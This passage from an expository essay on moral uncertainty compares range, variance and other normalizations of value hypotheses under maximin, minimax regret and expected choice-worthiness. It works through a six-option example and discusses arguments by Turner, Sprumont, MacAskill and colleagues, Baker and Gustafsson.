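The theorem also shows what a worst-case rule selects when the only hypotheses are opposites. Suppose the hypotheses in the six-option example are just u1 and −u1. An option's largest regret is then the larger of x and 1 − x, which is smallest for the option closest to the middle of the range. The rule therefore selects B, which scores 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The agent deliberately chooses this middling option because any gain under one hypothesis is an equal loss under the other.

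This limit always applies to very wide sets of hypotheses. A set that contains every reward function with values in some interval also contains a reversed version of each one, rescaled to fit the interval. Turner shows that the one-half bound then holds in every environment where the agent has a meaningful choice. An agent that adds hypotheses to be safe can therefore end up guaranteed no more than half of the attainable value. Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, so a list compiled only from behaviour would include the opposite of every candidate.

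Assigning probabilities to the hypotheses doesn't help if the agent has no idea which probabilities are right. Turner proves that the worst expected proportional regret over all probability distributions on the set of hypotheses equals the worst proportional regret over the set itself. They are equal because a distribution can put all its weight on the most damaging hypothesis.

Learning more about the true reward function can help, since the theorem covers only policies that don't depend on it. Suppose a supervisor can switch the agent to the right policy after t steps, and the agent can then always return to its starting state within k steps. The worst-case proportional regret is then at most 1 − γ^(t+k), where γ is the discount factor, by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. If γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5, the bound is about 0.14.

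Turner acknowledges that assuming a supervisor who can install any policy is unrealistic. Even with such a supervisor, an irreversible first move can leave every policy with a worst-case proportional regret of 1, the maximum, so Turner gives up on worst-case regret.

### Relative egalitarianism

None of this explains why an agent should equate the ranges. Economists have derived the scale from axioms about combining people's preferences. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weaken Arrow's conditions and show that only one rule satisfies the weaker set. The rule normalizes each person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. If we replace people with hypotheses, it selects A in the six-option example, where A totals 1.3, C totals 1.2 and B totals 0.8.

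Sprumont (2012), in *On relative egalitarianism*, keeps the scale but replaces the sum with leximin. The options are lotteries over a finite set of alternatives, and the rule must rank them for any combination of individual preferences. Sprumont proves that relative egalitarianism is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

- Pareto Principle: if everyone finds a at least as good as b, so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers a, society does too.
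- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which preferences.
- Preference for Compromise: suppose that people disagree about a and b and nobody is indifferent between them. If everyone ranks c above the one they like less, and no higher than the one they like more, then society ranks c at least as high as the worse of a and b.
- Independence of Inessential Expansions: adding options doesn't change the ranking of the old ones if nobody ranks a new option above their current best or below their current worst.
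- Separability: the ranking of a and b doesn't depend on the other preferences of people who are indifferent between them.

The first four axioms are enough to make society prefer whichever option has the higher minimum. Separability is needed only to get from maximin to leximin when there are three or more people.

The third axiom separates this rule from adding up utilities. In the six-option example, B is a compromise between A and C, because u1 ranks it below A and above C, while u2 ranks it above A and below C. Adding up utilities ranks B below both, which the axiom forbids, whereas relative egalitarianism ranks it above both.

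Sprumont concedes that the axiom favours even very poor compromises. Suppose that one option scores 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.01 under both. The third wins, although choosing it gives up almost all the value available under either hypothesis. Someone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to reject the axiom, and with it the derivation of maximin.

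The zero-one scale comes from Independence of Inessential Expansions. Without that axiom, a rule could measure a person's utility from an option by the share of acceptable lotteries that the person doesn't prefer to it, and still satisfy the other four axioms. Sprumont sees no compelling ethical reason for the axiom. He defends it mainly as a convenience, because it ensures that only fairly radical changes in the available options affect the ranking. The theorem therefore provides only weak support for equating ranges, even if one accepts its other assumptions.

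Part of the motivation for Sprumont's rule also weakens when it is applied to hypotheses instead of people. When two people have opposite preferences over just two alternatives, relative utilitarianism is indifferent between choosing one person's favourite and tossing a coin. Critics find the coin fairer, and Sprumont's rule ranks it higher. But *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* notes that one could object that it is impossible to be unfair to a theory. An agent that compromises between hypotheses needs a reason other than fairness, such as wanting to avoid a result that is terrible by the true standard.

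An agent that may randomize can find a better compromise than B. If it chooses A with probability 8/15 and C with probability 7/15, its expected normalized score is about 0.63 under both hypotheses. Kalai and Smorodinsky's bargaining theory also equalizes scores, and Sprumont credits them with the first modern version of the idea. Sprumont also describes a rule by Klaus Nehring that is closer to the case of value hypotheses. The rule is for a single decision-maker who knows nothing about the state of the world. It treats each extreme belief about the state as an imaginary person and picks an undominated mixture that gives all these people the same zero-one utility.

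### Why equate the range?

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli considered the zero-one rule arbitrary. Sen pointed out that one could just as well give the worst alternative a utility of 0 and make all the utilities add up to 1. Sepielli asked why Lockhart equalized the maximum and the minimum instead of, say, the maximum and the mean.

One reason to normalize by the range is that it has formal advantages. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong compares it with four alternatives, which equalize the distance from the mean to the best policy, the distance from the worst policy to the mean, the variance and the average difference between policies. He calls the range the "dumbest" of the five, but finds that only the range has all of the properties he tests for. It treats a utility function and its negative alike, unlike the two distances from the mean, and it is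 the only one of the five that always stays the same when someone adds a copy of an existing policy.

The last property is that irrelevant information does not affect range normalization. Suppose the agent will learn which of several worlds it is in before it acts, and two of these worlds differ only in something that doesn't affect utility under any hypothesis, such as whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder or bluer than expected. Treating them as one world should not change the scale, and it doesn't change the range, because the range of expected utility is the probability-weighted sum of the ranges in the separate worlds. If two worlds with a probability of 1/4 each have the same range, they contribute as much as one such world with a probability of 1/2. Variance and average difference lack this property, which Armstrong considers a big worry.

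*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* offers a geometrical argument that measures a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory that gives every option the same score. If the distance between two theories is the largest gap between their scores for any single option, then this distance is half the theory's range, so theories with equal ranges have equal influence. The paper prefers another distance, partly because range normalization gives too much influence to theories that put almost all options into two categories. However, measuring distance by the largest gap resembles the way a worst-case rule judges an option by its largest regret.

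### An outcome nobody would choose

The bottom of the scale is the hardest part to justify, because the worst option helps set the unit even though an agent looking for a good option does not plan to choose it. Armstrong finds it unclear why the worst case should matter, and suspects that using it exposes the agent to extortion.

Suppose, in the example, that someone who favours u1 makes D worse under u2, so that its score falls from 0 to −2. The range of u2 grows from 10 to 12. A's lowest normalized score, which comes from u2, rises from 0.3 to 0.42, while B's, which comes from u1, stays at 0.4. The agent therefore switches from B to A. Lowering D's score has reduced the influence of u2, even though A and B are unchanged and the agent would never have chosen D.

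A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly objects that the range lets far-fetched possibilities determine behaviour. The reply is that the range covers the expected utilities of policies, not every conceivable outcome. For instance, if even the most hostile policy has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing an outcome with a utility of −1,000,000, that outcome lowers the policy's expected utility by about 1. This answers the objection for disasters that the agent could hardly bring about, but not for those it could easily cause if it tried.

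Another reply is to exclude some options before measuring the range. Sprumont, following Dhillon and Mertens, includes only alternatives that are both feasible and just, where "just" means only ethically acceptable. A society with settled laws can often say which those are. An agent that is unsure what is valuable can't exclude an option as unjust without relying on one of the hypotheses it is unsure about. It could safely leave out dominated options such as D, as rules based on nadir points do, but an extortionist could respond with a threat that is dreadful under u2 and excellent under u1.

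Armstrong is most drawn to normalizing by the distance from the mean to the maximum. The mean is the expected utility of a random policy, and the purpose of an agent with a single utility function is to move from a random policy to the best one. The worst option has no special role in this normalization, although it still affects the mean.

### How capable the agent is

The best and worst policies also depend on what the agent can do. Suppose a more capable agent can choose any of the six original options or a seventh, F, which scores 20 under u1 and 0 under u2. The range of u1 doubles, so the normalized scores under u1 fall to 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. A's lowest score, 0.3, is now the highest of any option's, so the agent selects A. Two agents with the same hypotheses can therefore rank A and B differently because one has an extra ability that it would not use.

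Whether this is a fault depends on what the normalization is for. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes three purposes: describing how theories really compare, deciding how much weight to give them whatever the true comparison is, and putting theories that can't be compared on a common scale. If Lockhart's principle describes a real comparison, its dependence on what the agent can do is very odd, since learning a new skill shouldn't change how bad a lie is on one theory compared with another.

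Range normalization makes more sense if the principle only shares out influence over the agent's decisions. The range then measures how much better the outcome would be, according to a hypothesis, if the agent worked for its values instead of against them, and this naturally depends on the agent's powers. But the agent should not recalculate the range as it goes along. If one hypothesis concerns something that will mostly be settled tomorrow, little will remain at stake under it the day after, and a new normalization would stretch that remainder to the full scale.

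### Hypotheses that are indifferent

If a hypothesis ranks all the options equally, its range is zero and the formula divides by zero. An agent that maximizes expected choice-worthiness can leave such a hypothesis as it is, since it adds the same number to every option's total and so doesn't change their ranking. But if a maximin agent gives every option a score of 0 under the indifferent hypothesis, every option's lowest score is 0 and they all tie.

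When a hypothesis rates all options equally, the right score for each is 1, so that the hypothesis never binds. Lockhart's clause about equally right actions and Sprumont's definition both have this effect. Turner's convention of setting proportional regret to 0 is the same choice expressed as a loss. The choice matters less under leximin, which would break ties by looking at the other hypotheses.

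This leaves a discontinuity between indifference and the slightest preference. Suppose a third hypothesis, u3, gives C a score of 0.001 and every other option 0. Normalization turns these scores into 1 and 0, so C becomes the only option whose lowest score across the hypotheses is above 0, and the agent selects it. If u3 gave C a score of exactly 0, the agent would select B. A tiny preference under one hypothesis can thus override two hypotheses under which much more seems to be at stake.

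A defender of range normalization can reply that 0.001 is small only on an arbitrary scale. u3 multiplied by a million represents the same preferences, and nothing in those preferences makes the gap between C and the other options small compared with a gap under u1. This reply works if u3 covers only the six options. If u3 also covers options outside the menu, and the differences between those are far larger, the reply fails because u3 then implies that little is at stake in the present choice.

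## Variance and other measures of spread

Range normalization uses only the highest and the lowest score under each hypothesis. If B's score under u1 rose from 4 to 8, four of the six options would be close to the top of u1, but the unit would still be 10. Measures of spread that take in more of the scores would register the change. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares range with five other methods, each of which equalizes a different quantity across hypotheses:

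- Variance normalization equalizes the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean score.
- Mean absolute difference normalization equalizes the average gap between two options, taken over all pairs.
- Median deviation normalization equalizes the average distance from the median score. (Its full name is mean absolute deviation from the median.)
- Max-mean normalization equalizes the distance from the mean score to the highest.
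- Mean-min normalization equalizes the distance from the lowest score to the mean.

Max-mean comes from Sepielli's objection to the zero-one rule, and mean-min comes from Sen's objection to the same rule. Sen's proposal to make the utilities add up to 1 is equivalent to mean-min if every hypothesis covers the same number of options.

In the six-option example, the standard deviation is 3.86 under u1 and 3.20 under u2. Dividing by these numbers gives u2 about a fifth more weight relative to u1 than range normalization does. This changes the option MEC selects at equal credences from A to C, because A's normalized scores now add up to 3.53 and C's to 3.64.

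### Four shapes of theory

MacAskill and colleagues start the case for variance by describing four shapes that a theory's scores can have. Under a Top-Heavy theory, most options score near the top and a few score far below, as they would if value had a low upper limit and a very low lower limit. Under a Bottom-Heavy theory, the reverse holds, with most options near the bottom and a few far above. Under a Bipolar theory, options fall into two clusters. One example is a theory that forbids violating rights, permits everything else, and scores all violations about the same. Under an Outlier theory, most options score about the same, but a few are extremely good and a few are extremely bad.

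An example with ten options shows how the methods treat these shapes. Every theory's utilities run from 0 to 1. The Bipolar theory gives five options 1 and five options 0, and the Outlier theory gives one option 1, one option 0 and the other eight 0.5. The Top-Heavy theory gives nine options 1 and one option 0, and the Bottom-Heavy theory gives one option 1 and nine options 0. The table shows how many units separate the best option from the worst under each method.

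| Method | Bipolar | Outlier | Top-Heavy | Bottom-Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 2 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Median deviation | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Max-mean | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Mean-min | 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 10 |

Max-mean makes the gap nine times as large under the Top-Heavy theory as under its mirror image, and mean-min does the opposite. Since the two theories differ only in direction, MacAskill and colleagues reject both methods. They object to range because it gives Bipolar theories too much influence compared with Outlier theories.

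They illustrate this with Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% credence in a bounded form of utilitarianism. On the bounded theory, nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at Sophie's door, and she can save her family by lying. If the two theories have equal ranges, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. Under MEC, Sophie should therefore not lie, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%. At that credence, the lie would still count as much as the loss of 200 happy lives, if a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good. MacAskill and colleagues find this incredible.

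The example assumes that the range covers every decision Sophie might face. If it covers only lying and not lying, both theories have the same gap between the two options, and lying comes out better because she has 99% credence in utilitarianism.

Variance normalization reduces the problem, but how much it helps depends on how common extreme options are. When a theory puts all options into two groups, the gap between the groups is at least two standard deviations. Sophie weighs 1% of that gap against 99% of the value of saving her family. If the family has four members, she should lie only if the standard deviation of utilitarian value is below about 200 lives. A few options with ten billion lives at stake would push it far above that, so variance normalization permits the lie only if such options make up less than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of all options.

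### Equal say as distance

Examples can't rule out other methods that would do equally well, so MacAskill and colleagues look for a more general argument. They start from a principle of equal say, which requires that if an agent has equal credence in two theories, those theories have equal influence over its decisions.

Natural-looking comparisons can violate this principle badly. Suppose the stakes are equal for average and total utilitarianism in a world with one person. Then total utilitarianism determines almost every decision about population size, because the actual world contains billions of people. If the stakes are equal in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, average utilitarianism determines almost every decision. MacAskill and colleagues quote a calculation by Brian Hedden, who sets one unit of average welfare equal to one unit of total welfare. MEC then recommends raising the population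 from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness, unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism.

One way to make equal say precise is to extend the geometrical argument for range, in which a theory's influence is its distance from the nearest uniform theory (one that gives every option the same score). With n options, a theory's scores are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, and the uniform theories form a line through that space. The right unit depends on how we measure the distance to this line:

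- The l2 metric is ordinary straight-line distance. The nearest uniform theory gives every option the mean score, and the distance is the standard deviation times √n. In the six-option example, it is 9.45 for u1 and 7.84 for u2.
- The l1 metric adds up the gaps for all the options. The nearest uniform theory gives every option the median score, and the distance is n times the median deviation, which is 22 for u1 and 13 for u2.
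- The l-infinity metric, which counts only the largest gap, is the one that supports range. The nearest uniform theory is halfway between the best and worst scores, at a distance of 5 for both hypotheses.

Equal say therefore leads to variance, median deviation or range, but not to max-mean or mean-min. *Statistical normalization methods* favours straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but acknowledges that this preference may be a matter of mathematical taste and that infinitely many other metrics lie between l1 and l-infinity.

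### Equal say as voting power

The other argument uses the idea of voting power, the probability that one person's vote decides an election when every combination of the others' votes is equally likely. Theories don't each have one vote, so *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* instead considers what happens when the agent gains a tiny amount of credence, p, in a theory T.

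Suppose an agent gives extra credence p to a theory T that ranks A above B, while the agent's other credences favour B. The extra credence moves A ahead only if B's lead is smaller than about p times the gap between A and B under T. If we know nothing about the other credences, the probability of such a narrow lead is roughly proportional to that gap. The sum of these probabilities over all pairs of options is proportional to the mean absolute difference. Equalizing the mean absolute difference across theories therefore gives each theory the same chance of changing the decision.

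This leaves out how much the change matters. For a utilitarian, deciding whether to prick someone with a pin is far less important than deciding whether a million people die. If extra credence in T moves A ahead of B, the gain according to T is the gap between them. The expected gain is the probability of the change times this gap. Since that probability is itself proportional to the gap, the expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. The sum of the squared gaps over all pairs is proportional to the variance. Under variance, a gap of 10 therefore counts a hundred times as much as a gap of 1, compared with ten times under mean absolute difference.

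The proof requires that the agent measure the gain on the same normalized scale it uses to make decisions, because otherwise the gain has no definite size. It also assumes that the prior over theories treats all options symmetrically and that options are available independently of one another. These assumptions suit an agent who knows almost nothing about its future decisions, but many real agents can expect certain options to come up together.

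*Statistical normalization methods* tentatively prefers variance because it is the only unit that both arguments can support. But each argument supports variance only given a further choice, straight-line distance in the first and expected gains in the second.

### One unit and three zero points

Both arguments assume that the agent uses MEC, which ignores zero points. The distance argument depends on this directly, because adding a constant to every score moves a theory parallel to the line of uniform theories and leaves its distance from the line unchanged. MacAskill and colleagues say that setting every mean to zero, which turns the scores into the z-scores used in statistics, could be convenient but isn't necessary.

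Under maximin, the choice can depend on the zero point. The table gives each option's lowest score for three zero points, with every utility in the six-option example divided by its standard deviation.

| Option | Zero at the mean | Zero at the best option | Zero at the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.16 | −2.19 | 0 |
| B | −0.43 | −1.87 | 0.31 |
| C | −0.95 | −2.07 | 0.52 |
| S | −1.47 | −2.59 | 0 |
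| D | −1.09 | −3.12 | −0.94 |
| E | −0.78 | −2.81 | −0.62 |

When the zero is at the mean, maximin selects A, which is well above average under u1 and only slightly below average under u2. When the zero is at the best option, maximin becomes minimax regret and selects B. When the zero is at the status quo, S, maximin selects C, because under u2 A is no better than S and B is only slightly better.

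In this example, the choice of unit matters less than the choice of zero. The next table shows the same calculation for all six methods and for MEC with equal credences.

| Method | Unit of u1 | Unit of u2 | Maximin, zero at mean | Maximin, zero at best | Maximin, zero at status quo | MEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 10 | A | B | C | A |
| Variance | 3.86 | 3.20 | A | B | C | C |
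| Mean absolute difference | 5.07 | 3.93 | A | B | C | C |
| Median deviation | 3.67 | 2.17 | A | C | C | C |
| Max-mean | 4.33 | 6.50 | A | A | C | A |
| Mean-min | 5.67 | 3.50 | A | C | C | C |

With a zero at the mean or at the status quo, all six units lead to the same choice. The unit makes a difference only when the zero is at the best option. An argument for variance as a maximin agent's unit therefore addresses a choice that matters less than the choice of zero, at least here.

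The distance argument uses the nearest uniform theory only to measure a distance. It gives no reason to treat that theory's score under one hypothesis as equal to its counterpart's score under another, so it does not justify using that score as the zero. If the score were used this way, the zero would be the mean for variance, the median for median deviation, and the midpoint of the range for range. Variance and median deviation would then select A, and range would select B.

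The zero also determines whether an indifferent hypothesis that gives every option 0 can affect a maximin agent's choice. If the zero is at the best option, the indifferent hypothesis has no effect, because no other score is above 0. If the zero is at the status quo, the indifferent hypothesis lowers the minimum scores of B and C to 0, where they tie with A and S.

### Equal say under a worst-case rule

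The voting-power argument fails when the agent uses maximin or minimax regret. Neither rule uses credences, so a little more credence in a theory never changes the decision, whatever the unit. Every theory therefore has zero voting power in this sense.

We could instead measure influence by how often each hypothesis binds. Equal variance doesn't make this kind of influence equal, because it also depends on where the zero is set. With standard deviations as units and the zero at the mean, u1 and u2 bind on three options each. With the zero at the best option, u1 binds only on C and S, and u2 binds on the other four. With the zero at the status quo, u1 binds only on C, the two tie on S, and u2 binds on the other four.

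Equalizing variances also does not guarantee that maximin treats mirror-image theories alike. Suppose that a Top-Heavy theory gives one of ten options, H, a bad score and the other nine the same good score, while its Bottom-Heavy mirror image gives H the only good score. With equal variances and equal credences, MEC is indifferent between all ten options. If each theory's zero is at its mean score, H scores −3 under the Top-Heavy theory, while every other option's lowest score is −0.33. Maximin therefore rejects H, as the Top-Heavy theory recommends. If each theory's zero is at its best option, all ten options tie at −3.33. A cautious agent may have good reason to give a deep loss more weight than an equally large gain, but that reason comes from caution, not from giving the theories equal say.

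One part of the motivation for equal say still applies under maximin. MacAskill and colleagues want to avoid generally recommending actions that are very bad according to any theory in which the agent is highly confident. Maximin avoids, where possible, options that are very bad under any hypothesis on the list. But it gives the same protection to hypotheses the agent considers very unlikely, so it can't make influence proportional to credence.

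The Bipolar and Outlier theories illustrate what changes when a maximin agent normalizes by variance instead of range. Suppose the agent has measured the scale over the ten options described earlier but can choose between only three of them. The first is permitted by the Bipolar theory and ordinary under the Outlier theory, the second is forbidden but ordinary, and the third is permitted but catastrophic. The table gives their lowest scores.

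| Scale | Permitted, ordinary | Forbidden, ordinary | Permitted, catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, zero at worst | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance, zero at mean | 0 | −1 | −2.24 |
| Variance, zero at best | −2.24 | −2.24 | −4.47 |

Under range normalization, breaking the Bipolar theory's prohibition is exactly as bad as causing a catastrophe. Leximin would prefer the catastrophe, because the catastrophe's other score is 1 and the forbidden option's is 0.5. Variance normalization ranks the catastrophe lower whichever zero point is used, which is the result MacAskill and colleagues wanted when they gave Outlier theories more influence.

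In ordinary decisions, the result depends on where the zero is set. Suppose that the forbidden option is slightly better than the permitted one under the Outlier theory, as Sophie's lie is under utilitarianism. With the zero at the mean, maximin still selects the permitted option. Sophie's lie would not be selected even if she were almost certain of utilitarianism, so the objection to range also applies to variance. With the zero at the best of the ten options, both ordinary options have their lowest value under the Outlier theory, so maximin selects the forbidden one.

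### Counting options and comparing stakes

Variance depends on how the agent counts its options. If the agent in the six-option example separately lists two equally good ways of keeping the status quo, the standard deviation rises to 4.09 under u1 and falls to 2.97 under u2. With the zero at the best option, maximin then selects C instead of B, although the agent has learned nothing about A, B or C.

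MacAskill and colleagues answer this objection by giving each option a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. An agent who splits an option in two also splits its weight, so the variance stays the same. With weights, variance normalization can also cover many theories that have no best or worst option, which range normalization can't, as long as very high and very low scores are rare enough. However, someone has to choose the weights.

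MacAskill and colleagues themselves reject variance as an account of how theories really compare, for a different reason. They consider two forms of utilitarianism that agree about human welfare, one of which also counts animals. In their example, the first of three possible worlds contains no sentient creatures, the second contains 100 humans, and the third contains 100 humans and 800 animals. The worlds' values are 0, 100 and 100 if only humans count, and 0, 100 and 500 if each animal counts half as much as a human. Counting animals should not change the value of the humans, but after variance normalization the 100 humans are worth 2.1 units on the theory that excludes animals and only 0.46 on the one that includes them.

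MacAskill and colleagues also imagine someone called Meursault, who stops believing in the value of art, then in the importance of other people, and finally in his own happiness. It seems natural to say that he sees less and less value in the world. But variance normalization, like range normalization, would rescale his remaining values to the same total spread at each step, until he had none left. For such reasons, they use variance normalization only for theories that can't otherwise be compared.

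### Normalization against fanaticism

Variance normalization could also be used to guard against fanaticism, in which theories with tiny credences but enormous stakes dominate the decision. *Statistical normalization methods* gives the example of an agent who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has its remaining credence in a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two theories agree about the value of a life, a lie is in expectation about as bad as losing 10⁹⁴ lives, so MEC almost never permits one. Normalizing the theories reduces the weight given to lying, even if the original comparison was correct. This doesn't work if the second theory gives lying a score of minus infinity, because its variance is then not finite.

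Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that this defence gives up too much, because MEC was attractive partly for taking account of how much is at stake, and normalization removes this feature. He imagines an agent with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a self-styled religion that advises people to take it easy. It seems obvious that the agent should put much more effort into helping others than into bowling and drinking White Russians, but normalization gives Dudeism as much influence as Singer's view.

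Another of Baker's examples shows the benefit and the drawback of normalizing variance. A moderate theory gives two options scores of 10 and 5, and a fanatical theory gives them 5 and 1,000,000. The agent's credence in the fanatical theory is only 0.00001, but MEC selects the second option, whose expected score is about 15, compared with 10 for the first. If we normalize over these two options, the gap between them is two standard deviations under each theory, and the agent selects the first. But if the agent had equal credence in the two theories, it would be indifferent between the options, although the original gap was about 200,000 times larger under the fanatical theory.

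A defender of variance can reply that reading the stakes off the original numbers assumes a comparison between the theories. If there is no fact about how their units compare, normalization can't hide a difference in stakes. This reply doesn't help with Singer and Dudeism if the difference in stakes is as real as it seems. The agent would also have to decide which theories are comparable before normalizing them.

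Minimax regret is more vulnerable to fanaticism than MEC. With Baker's original numbers, the first option's maximum regret is 999,995 and the second's is 5, so the rule selects the second no matter how small the agent's credence in the fanatical theory is. Normalization makes the two regrets equal, so the options tie. The fanatical theory no longer dominates, but it still has as much influence as a theory that the agent considers almost certain.

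## The set of options over which a scale is measured

Baker's two options tie after normalization because the agent measures each theory's spread over those two options alone. If the agent also counted options it might face later, the gap between the two could be ordinary under one theory and huge under the other, and the tie would disappear. The set of options over which an agent computes a range, mean or variance is called the *reference set*. Taking the range as the unit and the worst option as the zero fixes a scale only if the reference set is also specified.

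### Deleting two options nobody would choose

D and E are worse than A under both hypotheses, so removing them takes away nothing the agent wants. Without them, u1 still runs from 0 to 10, but the lowest score under u2 rises from 0 to 3, which shrinks its range from 10 to 7. B's normalized score under u2 becomes (4 − 3)/7, or 0.14. The mean falls from 5.67 to 4 under u1 and rises from 3.5 to 5 under u2, and the standard deviations become 3.74 under u1 and 2.92 under u2. The table gives the new scores, where a standard score is the distance from the mean in standard deviations.

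| Option | Range, u1 | Range, u2 | Lowest | Standard score, u1 | Standard score, u2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.53 | 1.71 | −0.53 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.07 | −0.69 | −1.07 |

Range-normalized maximin switches from B to C, and maximin on standard scores switches from A to B. The shift in the zero points causes both changes. If only the units had changed, both rules would have selected A.

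With the zero at the status quo, maximin selects C before and after the deletion. Relative to S, A scores 10 on u1 and 0 on u2, B scores 4 and 1, and C scores 2 and 7. These differences don't involve D or E. The deletion can still change the units, but C wins as long as the unit of u1 is less than twice the unit of u2. This condition holds before and after the deletion, whether the unit is the range or the standard deviation.

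Plain minimax regret is also unaffected by the deletion, as it is by deleting any dominated option. Dividing each regret by the range removes this advantage. The normalized rule makes the same choices as range-normalized maximin, so it too switches from B to C.

Deleting options has an erratic effect on range normalization. Deleting only E changes nothing, because D still sets the bottom of u2. Deleting only D also leaves B the winner. If S, which is worse than B under both hypotheses, is deleted along with D and E, range-normalized maximin selects B again. Setting the bottom of each scale at the nadir point, the worst value among undominated options only, avoids these reversals.

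### Narrow and broad normalization

In Amartya Sen's terms, normalization is *narrow* if the reference set is the present menu and *broad* if it covers all the menus the agent might face. Lockhart's principle is narrow, since it gives every theory the same maximum and minimum value in each situation. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favors a broad version that gives every theory the same expected range, or the same expected variance, over those menus.

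The main argument for broad normalization is that some decisions matter more according to one theory than another. Whether to tell a lie may be a minor question for a utilitarian and a major one for a Kantian. Narrow normalization can't represent this difference because it rescales every theory's scores to the same range in every menu. Sepielli (2006) objected to Lockhart's principle on these grounds in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*.

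In a choice between just A and B, A is better by 6 under u1, and B is better by 1 under u2. Narrow range normalization turns both gaps into 1, so the options tie under maximin and under minimax regret. Suppose instead that the agent measures each range over all six options it might ever face. A's lowest score is then 0.3 and B's is 0.4, so maximin selects B. A's largest regret is 0.1 and B's is 0.6, so minimax regret selects A. The two rules always agree on a narrow range scale, but they can disagree on a broad one because the best available option may score less than 1.

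Broad normalization is harder to use because the agent has to know roughly where its present options lie among all possible options, and it will often have little idea. *Statistical normalization methods* replies that it aims to say which choices are correct, and that finding a rule people can follow is a separate problem. This reply is weaker for someone designing an artificial agent or a public policy, who needs a rule they can carry out.

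### Cycles across menus

Narrow normalization can also make an agent's choices cyclic. An appendix to *Statistical normalization methods* proves this with three theories and three options, here called X, Y and Z.

| Theory | Credence | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| T2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T3 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, every narrow statistical method gives the gap between them the same size under each theory. MEC then simply selects the option favoured by the theories with more total credence:

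- Between X and Y, it selects Y, which T1 and T3 favour with a total credence of 0.7.
- Between Y and Z, it selects Z, which T1 and T2 favour with a total credence of 0.7.
- Between Z and X, it selects X, which T2 and T3 favour with a total credence of 0.6.

*Statistical normalization methods* counts the cycle as a reason to reject narrow normalization, though not necessarily a decisive one, and gives more weight to the argument about stakes.

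Maximin on a narrow range scale doesn't produce this cycle. In each pair, each option scores 0 under at least one theory, so all three pairs tie. More generally, maximin on this scale prefers one of two options only if no theory ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher, and such preferences can't form a cycle. But leximin breaks the ties by counting the theories that favor each option, so it selects Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, which is the same cycle as MEC's.

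In the six-option example, when only two options are available at a time, A ties with C and C ties with D, yet A beats D. An agent that breaks ties freely could swap A for C and then C for D, and end up with an option that is worse than A under both hypotheses.

With menus of more than two options, maximin can reverse its choice between B and C. It selects B from all six options, but C from the four that remain when D and E are removed. Someone could exploit this reversal. Let C⁻ and B⁻ be copies of C and B that are worse by 0.1 under each hypothesis. An agent that holds B and may switch to A, C⁻ or S will switch to C⁻, whose lowest score is 0.19, compared with 0.14 for B. If it may then switch to A, B⁻, S, D or E, it will switch to B⁻, whose lowest score is 0.39. It has moved from B to B⁻ and lost 0.1 under both hypotheses. An agent that foresees the second offer can avoid the loss by refusing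 the first.

Fixing the scale in advance prevents these reversals under maximin, because each option then has a lowest score that doesn't depend on the menu. Minimax regret can still produce them. In Luce and Raiffa's example, its pairwise comparisons form a cycle even though the three acts share a single scale.

### Sequences that are worse under every hypothesis

Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objected that Lockhart's principle makes the ranking of two actions depend on which other actions are available, assigns inconsistent values, and can lead to a dominated course of action. The last objection concerns a series of choices, because in a single menu an option that is worse under every theory always has a lower expected normalized score than the one that dominates it, so MEC never selects it.

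*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) extends the objection to many rules that avoid intertheoretic comparisons. An agent has credence 0.5 in each of two theories, T1 and T2. It knows that a new paper will soon raise its credence in one of them, say to 0.6, but not which one. If the paper favours T1, the agent will choose between Up, which scores 5 under T1 and 1 under T2, and Down, which scores 4 under both. If the paper favours T2, Up will score 1 under T1 and 5 under T2, and Down will still score 4 under both.

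Each menu has two options that the theories rank in opposite ways. MEC with narrow range or variance normalization therefore follows the theory with more credence and selects Up in both cases, as does the rule of always following one's favourite theory. If T1 is true, the probability that the paper favours it is 0.6, so always choosing Up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 under T1. By symmetry, it is also 3.4 under T2. Always choosing Down yields 4 under both, so the agent knowingly follows a plan that is worse whichever theory is true.

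Gustafsson argues that the problem is general. Without comparisons between theories, the agent can say only that two theories disagree about each menu and that one is slightly more credible. The agent then seems to have no alternative to following the more credible theory.

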